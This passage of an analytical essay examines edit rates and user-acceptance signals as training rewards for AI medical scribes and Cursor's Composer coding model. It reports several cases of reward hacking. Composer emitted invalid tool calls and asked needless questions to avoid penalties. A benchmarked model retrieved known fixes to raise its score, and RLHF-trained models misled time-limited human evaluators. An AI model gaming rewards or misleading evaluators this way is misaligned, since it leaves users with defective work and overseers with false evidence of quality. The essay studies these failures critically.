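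Physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply edit figures for only 960 individual notes, or 12.7% of the total. The figures given earlier, a median of 9.0% of words changed and 14.9% of notes left untouched, come from this subset. Half of these notes had between 2.5% and 21.9% of their words changed.

Taylor and colleagues had physicians assess 356 of their own drafts for errors. The physicians reported no problems in 68% of them and rated how dangerous each error would be if nobody corrected it. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error posed a risk of serious harm. One of the errors rated most severe was a statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin. A doctor might correct that by changing a word or two, which would barely affect the edit rate.

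The published results don't show whether physicians edited the drafts with serious errors more than the others. Taylor and colleagues give no edit figures for the assessed drafts and don't report how many drafts were in both samples. The 960 notes were not a random selection, since the vendor had no note-level figures for some specialties. If they had been, about 45 of the assessed drafts would have an edit figure, and only two or three of those would contain a serious error. The overall percentages don't settle the question either, because they are equally consistent with physicians having corrected every error they reported and with every unedited note containing one.

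Linking the samples appears feasible, since the researchers matched all but nine of the assessments to the vendor's data on recording times. They say they are now studying how vendor metrics correlate with physicians' ratings. But even if every assessment were matched, errors that physicians overlooked would be missing from both the assessments and the edit data. Physicians who have just searched a draft for errors will also probably correct more of them than usual.

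Such numbers can be part of a decision to expand a program. When UC Davis Health announced its pilot results in October 2024, it reported that AI had generated 85% of the text in the notes and that the program was opening to more physicians. The announcement also listed time savings, patients' opinions of accuracy and the 48% of physicians who agreed that the scribe improved their notes. Its list of findings did not include the physicians' error reports. The announcement doesn't show that the 85% figure drove the decision, and the hospital said it would continue to monitor accuracy.

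Taylor and colleagues suggest using edit data more cautiously. They recommend tracking both heavily edited and untouched notes, partly to detect changes in how vigilantly physicians review. On this view, a rise in untouched notes is a reason to examine the reviewers as well as the drafts.

### Lowering the rate without reducing errors

A product team could meet an edit-rate target by making drafts more accurate, but it could also do so in other ways. The possibilities below follow from how the metrics work and are not accounts of what DeepScribe, Abridge or any other vendor has done.

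Vaguer wording would improve the rate under a rule that ignores additions. If the doctor lowered the patient's metformin dose to 500 mg but the draft gives the old dose of 1000 mg, she has to replace the number. If the draft says only that she adjusted the metformin, she can add the new dose without affecting the rate, or overlook the gap and sign a note with no dose. Vagueness would help less under a formula that counts every edit. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often made vague drafts more specific, for example by changing "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg.

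The team could also change the length of the notes. A shorter draft gives the doctor less text to change, so the number of edits per 100 notes would probably fall. Many clinicians want shorter drafts, so it is hard to tell a real improvement from the loss of facts that a doctor would have had to check. Under DeepScribe's 10% rule, longer drafts can help instead. A 180-word draft with 20 substituted words fails, at 11.1%. If the team adds 100 words of standard text that nobody needs to reword, the same 20 substitutions amount to 7.1% and the note passes. If the company divides by the length of the draft, the note would pass even if the doctor deleted all 100 words.

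Software design can also lower the measured edit rate. A team could place a large "sign" button under the draft and put the editing window several clicks away, or encourage doctors to make changes where the company doesn't count them. In the Melbourne study, the scribe's software stored the drafts, but the final notes were in the hospital's own system, and a researcher had to extract them by hand. A vendor that counted only the changes in its own window could have missed later corrections.

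DeepScribe and Abridge both link a highlighted passage in the note to the matching part of the conversation. This makes errors easier to find, so it may well increase editing. A company that cared only about its edit rate would have little reason to offer this feature.

Finally, the rate can fall because the mix of users changes. Suppose one group of doctors changes 8% of the words on average and another changes 34%, roughly the medians for family doctors and for ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis. The overall average is 21% if each group writes half of the notes, but 10.6% if the first group writes 90% of them. A company could halve its edit rate by selling to different specialties, without changing the software.

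If doctors who have to correct a lot tend to give up on a scribe, their edits disappear from the data and the average edit rate falls without anyone planning it. Only 20 of the 63 doctors with access to the scribe in Melbourne used it during the study.

### What vendors check besides edits

Both companies can reply that they don't rely on edits alone. At DeepScribe, auditors compare test notes with a reference note, fact by fact, and grade each defect by severity. DeepScribe says it may halt a release if these audits show a significant drop in quality. It can also set limits on particular defects, such as the number of wrong medications per thousand notes. After a release, its reviewers examine notes from actual visits, some chosen at random and others in response to customer feedback. A random sample can include notes that no clinician edited, so reviewers can find errors that the edit rate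 misses. The company also tests its reviewers on notes with known defects.

These audits depend on a complete reference note. Oleson writes that a human expert writes it from the visit, but DeepScribe says in its description of its quality system that a model first drafts a detailed note and at least two reviewers then correct it. Reviewers can overlook errors in that draft just as doctors can. If the draft omits an allergy and none of the reviewers notice, the reference note omits it too, and the audit may not count the same omission in the product's note as a defect.

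Oberst and colleagues name the star ratings that users give notes, rather than the edit rate, as Abridge's primary measure of the whole system. Over three months, these ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5 for visits in English. Star ratings have a similar weakness to the edit rate, since a doctor who missed an error may still give the note five stars.

Abridge's release process offers better protection. It includes the blinded comparisons mentioned earlier, with a statistical test that lets the company stop a trial as soon as the result is clear without raising the risk of a false positive. Abridge then releases the new version to a small group of early users it has trained to edit with particular care. These users should have a higher d than ordinary customers, so a low edit rate from them is better evidence of an accurate draft. But their vigilance may not carry over to the wider release.

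Abridge also looks for unsupported statements before the doctor sees the draft. Its paper *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a model that checks each claim against the conversation and a second system that corrects a flagged claim, deletes it, or leaves it in place if it judges the flag mistaken. On an internal benchmark, the checking model caught 97% of unsupported claims, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This check targets plausible inventions, which doctors may miss. But it starts from the claims in the draft, so it offers less protection against omissions. If the draft garbled an allergy, for instance, deleting the claim would remove the false statement but leave the real allergy out of the note.

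DeepScribe and Abridge also treat hard-to-notice errors differently. The mildest grade on DeepScribe's severity scale is for a defect "so immaterial that it is unlikely to be noticed". Abridge considers errors that affect care especially severe when they are subtle, and gives a slightly wrong dose as an example. Abridge's approach fits the problem of retained errors better, because a wrong digit can look normal and a doctor may overlook it.

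Checks of this kind require skilled people and cover far fewer notes than edit rates do. DeepScribe calculated its edit rate from about 135,900 notes, its defect rates from 100 and its transcription accuracy from only 10, which Oleson attributes to the cost of the work. In the editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) suggest a commercial reason why so little safety data is public. Many scribes fall outside the rules for medical devices, so no regulator demands a rigorous safety evaluation, and companies seem to gain little by publishing one. Comparisons by outsiders can also be limited. Guo and colleagues studied two vendors' scribes at Irvine but called them only Vendor A and Vendor B to preserve contractual and institutional confidentiality.

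## Fine-tuning on clinicians' edits to hospital summaries

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer trains a drafting model on clinicians' edits. It estimates that, in a collection of 30,000 real patient visits, more than 45% of the AI-drafted notes that clinicians edited contained at least one edit that the model's input did not support. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with the company Abridge, and the sixth acknowledges its support for his laboratory. Abridge has an interest in making edits useful for training, but the study's main result is evidence against training on them carelessly.

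The visits covered more than 50 specialties, and the researchers examined the assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the diagnosis and next steps. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing an unsupported edit. One researcher checked a random 20 encounters and confirmed 80%, so an estimated 45.6% of notes (57% × 80%) had an unsupported edit. With so few checks, sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 52%. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out any unsupported edits the model missed.

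Guo and colleagues' interviews with 30 clinicians, all users of Abridge's scribe, suggest where such edits come from. An oncology clinician explained that billing rules require the note to list every detail of a consent discussion, far more than a doctor would naturally say to a patient. A psychiatry clinician described the work as inferring what patients mean from what they say. Several clinicians wanted the scribe to read the patient's existing health record and reuse the history there.

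### How a true addition teaches a model to invent

Suppose the doctor treating the patient with the painful knee opens his lab results after the visit and adds a sentence to the note: "HbA1c was 7.2% last month." HbA1c measures average blood sugar, and nobody mentioned it during the visit. The sentence is true and improves the note.

A developer then fine-tunes the scribe on the transcript and the signed note. Training makes the model more likely to write the sentence about HbA1c from a transcript that doesn't contain the result. Because the transcript doesn't show where the 7.2% came from, the model can learn only that notes about patients on metformin often include an HbA1c result, and roughly what the numbers look like. For the next patient on metformin, it may therefore write a plausible result without any data from the test.

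More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose doctors add a result to 60% of such notes. The model that best fits those notes will assign a 60% probability to including one. If it always writes the most probable text, it may include a result in every such draft, usually with the wrong number.

### An earlier method that trusted every edit

Abridge had worked on training models on edits before. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) used 215 AI-drafted notes from 10 physicians, which doctors and scribes had edited during their normal work. They trained on 70 of the notes and kept the rest for testing.

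Their method aligns the draft with the edited version, then lowers the probability of words the user removed and raises the probability of words the user kept or added. For example, if the user changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", training lowers the probability of "takes", "one" and "daily". If the model gives a word probability p, the penalty is −log p for a word the user kept or added and −log(1 − p) for a word the user removed, so the penalty for a removed word grows with the probability the model gave it.

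Some edits corrected important errors. In one case, a patient told the doctor he had no chest pain, but the draft said only "chest pain", and the user changed it to "Denies chest pain". An edit like this is good training data because the conversation contains everything the model needs to write the correct version.

On new notes, the method brought drafts slightly closer to the edited versions than ordinary fine-tuning did. The score for overlapping words rose from 57.8 to 58.4 out of 100, and the score for overlapping medical concepts rose from 61.0 to 62.1. But both scores rise with any match to the edited text, so a model would score higher for reproducing a doctor's unsupported addition.

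Jeong and colleagues criticize the earlier work for assuming that every edit can serve as ground truth. Yao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem in their ethics statement, where they wrote that a developer doesn't know whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference, and that future work needs to separate the two.

### Clinical, grounded and global edits

Jeong and colleagues separate them by breaking each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single reason. They then classify each atomic edit in up to three ways.

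A clinical edit changes the medical content of the draft. It may correct a fact, add missing information, cut something inessential, replace a vague term with a specific one, or change how certain a statement sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only the format, organization or style.

A clinical edit is **grounded** if the model's input supports the change and **ungrounded** if it relies on information or judgment from elsewhere. Jeong and colleagues stress that an ungrounded edit may well be correct.

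A **global** edit is one most clinicians would make to the same draft, while a **personal** edit reflects the habits of one clinician or a small group.

The table applies these labels to hypothetical edits to the knee patient's note. The last two columns show what happens to each edit under the two filters the researchers tested, which are described below.

| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | Global or personal? | Grounded filter | Grounded + global filter |
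|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "left knee" to "right knee", as the patient said | Yes | Yes | Global | Keeps | Keeps |
| Adds an HbA1c result from the laboratory system | Yes | No | Global | Undoes | Undoes |
| Cuts the patient's remark about gardening | Yes | Yes | Personal | Keeps | Undoes |
| Turns a paragraph into bullet points | No | – | Personal | Keeps | Undoes |
| Fixes a misspelled word | No | – | Global | Keeps | Keeps |

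Personal differences between clinicians can account for much of the editing. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) examined replies to patients' messages and found that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would reduce the second clinician's edits by only 24%. The best models did about as well, at 25–26%. A draft could therefore read like a competent colleague's work and still need extensive editing.

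Training on clinicians' editing habits can also remove content that other clinicians want. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a small model that a telehealth team fine-tuned on real clinicians' edits. The model shortened the history section of notes by 17%, apparently largely by cutting repetition, but it also cut some pertinent negatives, which are statements that the patient lacks a symptom relevant to the diagnosis. In interviews by Guo and colleagues, a primary care clinician said that pertinent negatives were what they usually had to add.

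### Simulating the edits

Real drafts and their edited versions are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly synthetic dataset from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They selected 5,821 admissions with a clinician-written "brief hospital course", the section of a discharge summary that covers the main events, diagnoses and treatments.

Three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) each drafted this section from the patient's earlier notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then stood in for the clinician, editing each draft first to match the medical content of the real clinician's summary and then to match its style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and considered all of them reasonable.

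GPT-5.5, which simulated the clinician, had instructions to correct every conflict between the draft and the clinician's summary and to add every detail that appeared only in the summary, so the detection probability d is 1 by design for these kinds of errors. It also had to keep specific findings that appeared only in the draft, since clinicians vary in what they choose to mention. An invented finding could therefore survive if the clinician's summary didn't mention it. Real clinicians can also miss errors because they are tired, rushed or too trusting. The simulation doesn't represent this, so the study can't show how training responds to errors missed for those reasons.

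The simulated edits also seem much heavier than real ones. Editing increased the average length of Qwen's drafts from 107 to 305 words and of Gemma's from 192 to 369, so the added words alone make up about 65% and 48% of the final text, respectively. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note, and in the data Yao and colleagues used, about 6% of the text changed.

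Ungrounded edits were also common. In the dataset based on Llama's drafts, GPT-5.5 later classified about 28% of all edits as ungrounded, or about seven per summary. Some of these were probably grounded in notes that the database lacks. For the 30,000 real visits, the researchers estimated only how many notes had at least one ungrounded edit. If most of those notes had just one or two, training on real edits may do less damage than the experiment suggests.

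### Undoing the unwanted edits

The researchers address the problem by filtering the edits before training. GPT-5.5 reads the draft, the edited version and all the patient's earlier notes, then lists the atomic edits and labels each one. The filter undoes the unwanted edits by removing additions, restoring deletions and reversing substitutions. GPT-5.5 then repairs any broken sentences, though skipping this step made little difference to the results.

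The filter can only be as good as the labels. The researchers compared them with the judgments of clinical experts:

| Distinction | Agreement with experts | Drafts from |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24 edits) | All three models |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 78% (117 of 150 edits) | Gemma |
| Global or personal | 52% (13 of 25 edits) | All three models |

Agreement on groundedness was similar for the other two models, at 80% for Qwen and 75% for Llama. The 52% for global and personal edits is about what a coin toss would give, because the researchers had picked nearly equal numbers of each. Part of the difficulty lies in the question itself, since the three experts who labelled each edit agreed unanimously on only 64% of these cases. People also find other ways of classifying edits hard. The eight coders in the content analysis by Guo and colleagues reached only moderate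 agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

Restoring the draft's wording can also train the model on its own errors. Suppose a draft includes a made-up allergy to sulfa drugs, and the doctor checks the health record and changes "sulfa" to "penicillin". If nobody mentioned an allergy during the visit, the edit is ungrounded, and the filter could restore "sulfa". A developer could avoid this by leaving the whole sentence out of the training text.

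The filter also examines only what the reviewer changed, so any error that the doctor overlooked stays in the training text.

### Closer to the clinicians, further from the record

Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each of the three models on its own edited drafts, with and without the filters. They measured agreement with clinicians using MEDCON, a 0-to-1 score of how much the medical concepts in two texts overlap. They measured faithfulness to the patient's earlier notes with three other scores, including a five-point accuracy rating.

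Training on the unfiltered edits made all three models agree more with the clinicians and made all three less accurate:

| Model | MEDCON before | MEDCON after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

A developer who looked only at how closely the drafts resembled clinicians' summaries would have considered this a clear success.

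Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for 10 admissions without knowing which model had written them. In 8 cases, they judged the summary from the model not trained on edits to be better grounded than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the automatic scores.

To find out whether the ungrounded edits were responsible, the researchers undid randomly chosen fractions of them and trained Qwen again each time:

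| Qwen's training data | MEDCON | Share of claims supported by earlier notes | Accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| Edits with no filter | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| Half of ungrounded edits undone | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.40 |
| Three quarters undone | 0.376 | 82.8% | 2.72 |
| All undone | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

Accuracy rises with each step, which is good evidence that the ungrounded edits caused most of the damage. Undoing all of them reduced the gain in MEDCON by only about 7%. The reduction was small partly because the researchers had removed unsupported statements from the clinicians' summaries used to calculate MEDCON, so imitating ungrounded edits could do little to raise a model's score. The reduction might have been larger against the full summaries.

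The filtered models also write longer summaries, and the groundedness scores are averages and proportions, so they don't show the total number of errors. Qwen's average summary grew from 109 to 220 words after filtered training, while the share of unsupported claims rose from 10% to 12%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, each summary would contain more than twice as many unsupported claims as before, and a reviewer would have more errors to find. It would also contain many more supported claims, so the longer summaries may well be more useful. By the same calculation, summaries from the model trained on raw edits would contain about six times as many unsupported claims as those from the original model.

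The benefit of filtering also depends on which model does it. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 labeled and undid the edits, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85, compared with 3.32 when GPT-5.5 did. Gemma ended up above its original 2.32 with either filter.

Undoing personal edits as well as ungrounded ones gave Qwen and Llama their best groundedness scores but reduced their agreement with clinicians. The nurse practitioners judged the resulting summaries better grounded than the untrained model's in 5 cases and worse in 4. When the filter undid only ungrounded edits, they judged 3 better grounded, 6 equal and 1 worse. The labels for personal edits were barely more accurate than chance, so the stricter filter probably removed many useful corrections along with edits that were matters of taste.

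### When the reviewer knows more than the model

The errors discussed so far escape because the reviewer doesn't notice them, so the edits contain too little information. Training on the doctor's HbA1c edit makes the model worse because the edit contains too much information, even though she noticed that the result was missing and added the right number.

This is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a causal Goodhart effect. The doctor's access to the laboratory system explains both why the result appears in the note and why it is correct. A model that learns to include a result reproduces only the first effect, so its drafts come to resemble accurate notes without becoming accurate.

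More careful review would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because a doctor who checks the health record thoroughly will find more to add. All three models again became less grounded on every measure when Jeong and colleagues trained them on summaries that clinicians had written entirely themselves, so the problem can also occur without editing.

Jeong and colleagues did not train any model to minimize edits, and no clinician edited the new drafts, so the study doesn't show whether the edit rate would have fallen. A calculation suggests that an edit count could reward this kind of invention even if doctors corrected every error. If the draft leaves out the HbA1c result, a doctor who wants it has to add five words. If the draft includes the sentence with a wrong number, she has to change one word, while a doctor who doesn't want the sentence has to delete all five. If a share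 q of doctors want it, leaving it out requires 5q word edits on average, and making up a number requires q + 5(1 − q). Inventing a result therefore takes fewer edits whenever q is above 5/9, or about 56%, even if the number is always wrong.

Giving the model the missing information would remove the reason to filter these edits. If the scribe could read the laboratory results, the HbA1c sentence would be grounded, and training on it would teach the model to look the number up. Some of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed already supply missing information by describing their examinations aloud as they go, so that the recording contains what the note will need.

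## Cursor's coding model, rewarded when its edits persist

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI and trains its own coding model, Composer, on how people respond to the model's work. It collects these responses continuously and can release a retrained model every five hours, whereas Jeong and colleagues trained each of their models on a fixed collection of edits. Cursor has described two cases in which the model avoided bad rewards without doing better work.

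### From accepted suggestions to persistent edits

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a feature that suggests the next change while a developer types and applies it if the developer presses the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore earns more by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%.

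The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. That helps developers who find bad suggestions distracting. But developers usually press Tab before running the code, so acceptance shows only that the suggestion looked right.

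Other developers of coding tools have used acceptance too, though their accounts are less detailed. Jain cites Parth Thakkar's 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, which found a small model that scored each situation on 11 features and suppressed suggestions when the score was below 15%. Cursor's best guess is that the score predicted acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open rebuild of the Tab method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The team lacked enough live users, so another language model graded the suggestions. A small model's average grade rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this doesn't show whether developers would have accepted more of its code or whether the code worked.

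Composer does larger jobs than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on live use. The company releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of user interactions and converts them into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and tests the result. If the new version shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle.

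The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best on data from the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor uses live users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can also sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and will try tricks there to earn more reward.

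### What the A/B test measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. It reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe similar measures that Cursor uses elsewhere. Its "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's proposed code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals, which is roughly the opposite of an edit rate. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. If a user pastes in a stack trace, the report a program prints when it crashes, Cursor takes this as reliable evidence that the agent failed.

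Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward formula. Jackson and colleagues write that the reward comes from users' responses and that part of it depends on the model's edits. Edit persistence is probably one factor, since it is the first result they report, but they don't say so.

They also don't report the number of users, the margin of error, the starting rates or how long an edit had to last to count as persistent. Most importantly, they omit the number of defects in the code that persisted. Without it, a rise in persistence is as ambiguous as a fall in edits, because the new version may have made fewer defects or users may have noticed fewer of them.

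The persistence rate can also rise because the model makes fewer risky edits, which is much how one of the two reward hacks worked. Suppose users keep 90% of 80 routine edits and half of 20 risky ones, or 82 out of 100. If the model asks a question instead of making 6 of the risky edits, users keep 79 out of 94, or 84%. This increase is slightly larger than the one Cursor reported, even though none of the code has improved. Cursor tracks how often Composer edits, so it may have ruled out this explanation, but the published results don't include the editing rate.

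### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so an attempt with one could never receive a negative reward. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how training could encourage a behaviour that never appeared in the training data, but there is a simple way it could happen. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, and training makes each of them less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so responses left out of the training data, including broken calls, become more likely. On an easy task, valid attempts succeed, so training makes them more likely and broken calls less likely. The Cursor team describes the model as breaking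 its calls "deliberately", but this process requires no intention.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

In the other hack, Composer began asking the user clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. This behaviour is harder to recognise as a fault than a broken tool call, because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous.

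Suppose, as a simplified illustration of the incentive, that an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she undoes it.

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Average reward for editing | Better choice if a question earns 0 | Better choice if a question earns −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | Edit | Edit |
| 60% | +0.2 | Edit | Edit |
| 40% | −0.2 | Ask | Edit |
| 20% | −0.6 | Ask | Ask |

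In this version, the model still makes any edit that is more likely than not to succeed. Composer's real reward had what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk, which they don't describe, and because of it the incentive to ask never reversed. They write that the editing rate would have dropped precipitously without intervention. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, in ways they don't specify, until the rate stabilised.

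In the knee patient's note, marking a gap led to five edited words, so training to minimise edits discouraged the model from admitting uncertainty. Composer faced no penalty for asking questions and asked too many. Whether a model admits uncertainty too rarely or too often can therefore depend on how heavily the reward penalises doing so, and a developer has to set that penalty by judgment.

Cursor has continued to find such side effects. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the next model started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments during training, or used only the terminal and ignored its other tools. Cursor says it adds rewards for particular behaviours when it sees problems like these. It also tests for the opposite of the clarifying-question hack by asking questions that the model should answer without editing any code.

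### Do users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain a loophole. But they argue that exploits are harder to get away with. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

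There is good evidence for the claim about simulations. When Cursor audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from software problems, it found that 63% of the successful solutions by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. After Cursor blocked these lookups, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A user with a new bug would have noticed the difference, because there would be no published fix to retrieve.

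The two Composer hacks support the argument less well. Cursor's engineers noticed the falling editing rate through their own monitoring, and the post mentions no user reports of either problem. Users' responses were already part of the reward when it encouraged both behaviours. The engineers could also detect both hacks by counting, because broken calls produce errors and skipped edits lower the editing rate.

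When a user doesn't notice a defect, engineers have nothing similar to count. The code stays in place, so it counts as persistent, and the model isn't penalized for the error. The user then moves on to her next feature, which Heule and Katz treat as a strong signal that the agent did its job.

Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. This is true, but whether the reward captures what users want is in dispute. Users want code that works, but their responses can only reflect the problems they have found.

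Even experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool is helping or hindering them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers worked on real tasks with and without AI tools, mostly Cursor. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that they took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used models from early 2025 and measured speed, so it doesn't show how many defects developers miss today.

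Many users also check edits less than they used to. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, discussing usage data that Cursor released in 2026, reports that the share of Cursor's developers who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from 10% to about 40% in a month. (The newsletter's heading calls this a share of changes, so it is unclear exactly what was measured.) Cursor also says that the median pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to a project, more than doubled in size during 2026. If nobody reads an edit, its survival reveals little about its quality unless something later breaks.

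### Tests, crashes and time

Code often breaks where someone can see it. A compiler rejects some mistakes, automated tests catch others, and a program may crash the first time a user runs it. Version control records who changed which line and when. A clinical note has no comparable safeguard, since the record system will usually accept a note that names the wrong knee. A user who never read Composer's edit may still discover the error and paste in the stack trace, so d, the chance of detection, doesn't depend only on how carefully people read.

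Cursor can also test its model's code without waiting for users to respond to it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes extensive training on simulated coding tasks, with rewards for correct and concise code. Before releasing each new version from live training, Cursor runs it on its own benchmark, CursorBench. These checks make it harder for a model to start writing code that users keep but that fails obvious tests.

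They help less with errors that tests don't cover. Suppose Composer writes a function that opens a customer's invoice but doesn't check whether the person asking is that customer. The function works for honest users and passes any test that requests only the user's own invoices, so it could stay in the codebase for years.

Even a defect that eventually causes trouble may do so too late to affect training. Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor's 2026 usage report also measured whether AI-written lines were still present after 60 minutes, though the presenter of the company's video *How are coding agents changing software engineering?* concedes that the right interval is debatable. Problems in finished code can take much longer to surface. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed lines that developers had merged into 215 open-source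 projects. Among the lines that were later changed, the median time to change was about 40 days.

Waiting for later evidence conflicts with the need for fresh data. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 versions in a week, so a week-old model would have been replaced many times before a bug report about it arrived. Jackson and colleagues expect this conflict to grow as agents work for hours on their own, but they also expect clearer feedback, because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

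### Defects in code that people accepted

Studies of public projects have so far found little sign that code from coding agents causes more trouble after developers accept it. It should cause more trouble if the agents mostly produced defects that slipped past review.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones. Developers reverted 11.4% of Cursor's merged pull requests within 90 days, close to the human rate of 11.5%. The other agents ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin. Kraishan also searched the added lines for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the code. This search can find problems that nobody has noticed. It flagged 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. But it detects only suspicious patterns, so it would miss a forgotten permission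 check like the one in the invoice example.

Rahman and colleagues found that developers didn't modify agents' code sooner than human code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of changes to agents' code, compared with 32.5% of changes to human code. Most changes to agents' code therefore had some other purpose, such as adding a feature. This makes persistence a noisy reward, since developers can replace sound code and leave bugs in place.

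A larger census, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), checked for each human bug fix whether an AI agent had made the previous change to the same file. This happened less often than the agents' share of all changes would predict, at 0.33 times the expected rate for Claude Code and 0.56 times for another agent, Aider. But the previous change didn't necessarily cause the bug, and the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed.

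These results count against the idea that accepted AI code is generally worse than human code. They are weaker evidence about hidden defects, because reverts and bug fixes happen only after someone finds a problem. Developers may also give agents easier tasks.

None of the three studies tests what happens when a company trains a model on whether its edits persist. Both Kraishan and Rahman et al. examined pull requests from before August 2025, and Cursor introduced Composer that October. The census figures on bug fixes cover Claude Code, Aider and OpenHands, but not Cursor.

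## Experiments in which training on human approval raised approval but not accuracy

Researchers who know the correct answer to every item in an experiment can count even the errors that nobody notices. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, asked people to judge the outputs under a time limit, and compared the verdicts with the correct answers. People approved the outputs more often after the training, although the models had barely become more accurate. Researchers who later tried to reproduce part of the study traced much of that part's result to faults in the training setup.

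### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

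For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. For programming, they hired 10 engineering and computer science students. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct verdicts.

These evaluators played no part in the training. For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions of the model, each using a different reward model to predict how people would rate an answer. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote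 only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
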